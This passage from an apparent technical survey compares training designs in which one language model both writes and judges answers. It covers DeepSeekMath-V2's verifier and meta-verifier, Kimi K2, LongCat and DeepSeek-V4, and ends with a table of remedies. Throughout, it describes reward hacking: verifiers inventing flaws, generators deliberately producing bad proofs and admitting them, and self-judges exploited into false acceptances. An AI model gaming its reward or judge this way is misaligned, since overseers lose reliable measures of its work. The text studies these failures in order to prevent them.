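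### How large models combine the roles

Developers of large models often combine several of these protections. Their reports describe how the systems work but provide little evidence about whether sharing weights helps or hurts.

**DeepSeekMath-V2.** Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give a detailed account of a DeepSeek model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its training alternates between the two roles:

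1. Experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier earns rewards for matching their scores. It also has to describe any flaws.
2. A meta-verifier, trained on experts' ratings of such descriptions, checks whether the flaws are real. Without this check, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing a flaw.
3. A proof generator starts from the verifier's weights and trains with the verifier's scores as its reward.
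4. Further fine-tuning combines both skills in one model, which becomes the starting point for the next verifier.

The roles inherit each other's weights between phases, but the generator has its own copy while it trains, so its updates can't change the verifier scoring it. This is close to Chen and Pan's locked judge, but the verifier is refreshed after each phase.

The generator also assesses its own proofs, and its reward discourages one form of cheating. If the output is in the right format, the reward is

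$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the quality of its written assessment. A worthless proof that the generator correctly scores as 0 earns at most 0.24, while a correct proof earns at least 0.76. The generator therefore gains little by writing an obviously bad proof and admitting it, a trick that another model learned when its reward simply added the two parts together.

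Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's flaw descriptions from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the gain could come from the verifier exploiting it. Wu and Raghunathan tried the same idea with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, because they didn't have DeepSeek's, and found little effect. Their models and tasks were different, so this doesn't refute Shao and colleagues' result.

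The final model's competition results are stronger evidence that the design can work, because human experts graded the proofs. The same model wrote and checked the proofs in repeated rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones. The system analyses each proof many times and accepts a claimed flaw only if most meta-verification checks confirm it. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts but give no figure. The labels could be more reliable than those in Chen and Pan's failed refresh because the system uses extra computation to produce them, and because confirming a specific flaw is easier than finding one. The experiments don't include a version that keeps the two roles in separate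 models throughout, so they can't show whether passing weights between the roles helped.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI updates Kimi K2's self-critic using tasks with verifiable rewards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds that Kimi K2 uses explicit criteria for success and tool use when generating data and training the policy. The verifiable tasks give the critic an external check, but this may not protect it on open-ended tasks. A critic could become accurate on mathematics and still score essays too highly. Measuring its accuracy throughout training on a fixed set of human-rated essays would test this.

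*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. When the model's answers stop improving, training adds a phase in which the model judges its own recent attempts, with an emphasis on difficult cases. This phase ties the influence of judging to the quality of the attempts, so the model can't gain simply by getting better at judging bad work.

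Running the judging phase only when it is needed limits how often the two objectives compete. The report states that this phase speeds up learning and improves answers, but it gives no figures for this. It does include a controlled comparison for another part of the training, which exposes the model to unreliable tools and unclear instructions. A similar comparison with and without the judging phase would show whether that phase helps, but testing the effect of sharing one network would also require a separate judge.

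DeepSeek-V4's policy uses written scoring criteria to judge its own answers to hard-to-check tasks. Where *DeepSeek-V4* describes this joint design, it gives no measurements to support its claims and no comparison with a frozen or separate judge.

DeepSeek-V4's training also separates subjects. Developers first train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. The final model then learns to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on text it writes itself. This replaces an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, so training on one subject no longer interferes with another during reinforcement learning. But this method doesn't separate answering from judging within a specialist, and the final model can inherit any bad habits a specialist learned from its own judgments.

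### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Main target | Measured result | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient surgery, adapters for each role, or alternating phases | Gradient conflict | Small, uncertain or matched by tuned loss weights | Extra computation or tuning |
| Gold and replayed labels, repeated votes, and a penalty on "Yes" | Judge rewriting | IFEval rose from 73.9% to 77.0% in 100 steps | Labelled judgments, many votes, no long test |
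| Locked judge | Judge rewriting | Removed 89% of the shared-weight effect | Exploitation continues, and the judge becomes outdated |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Exploitation | No strength allowed learning and kept outside scores acceptable | Can suppress learning |
| Outside scores for 1/16 of images, with noisy copies | Exploitation | GenEval of 60.2, compared with 44.9 for the locked judge alone | Needs an outside scorer; tested only on images |
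| Judge commits to an answer first | Exploitation | False acceptances fell from 71.9% to 1.2% | Needs a capable judge and answers that are easy to compare |
| Self-judge gives only feedback | Exploitation | First-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% | Needs an answer key for the reward |
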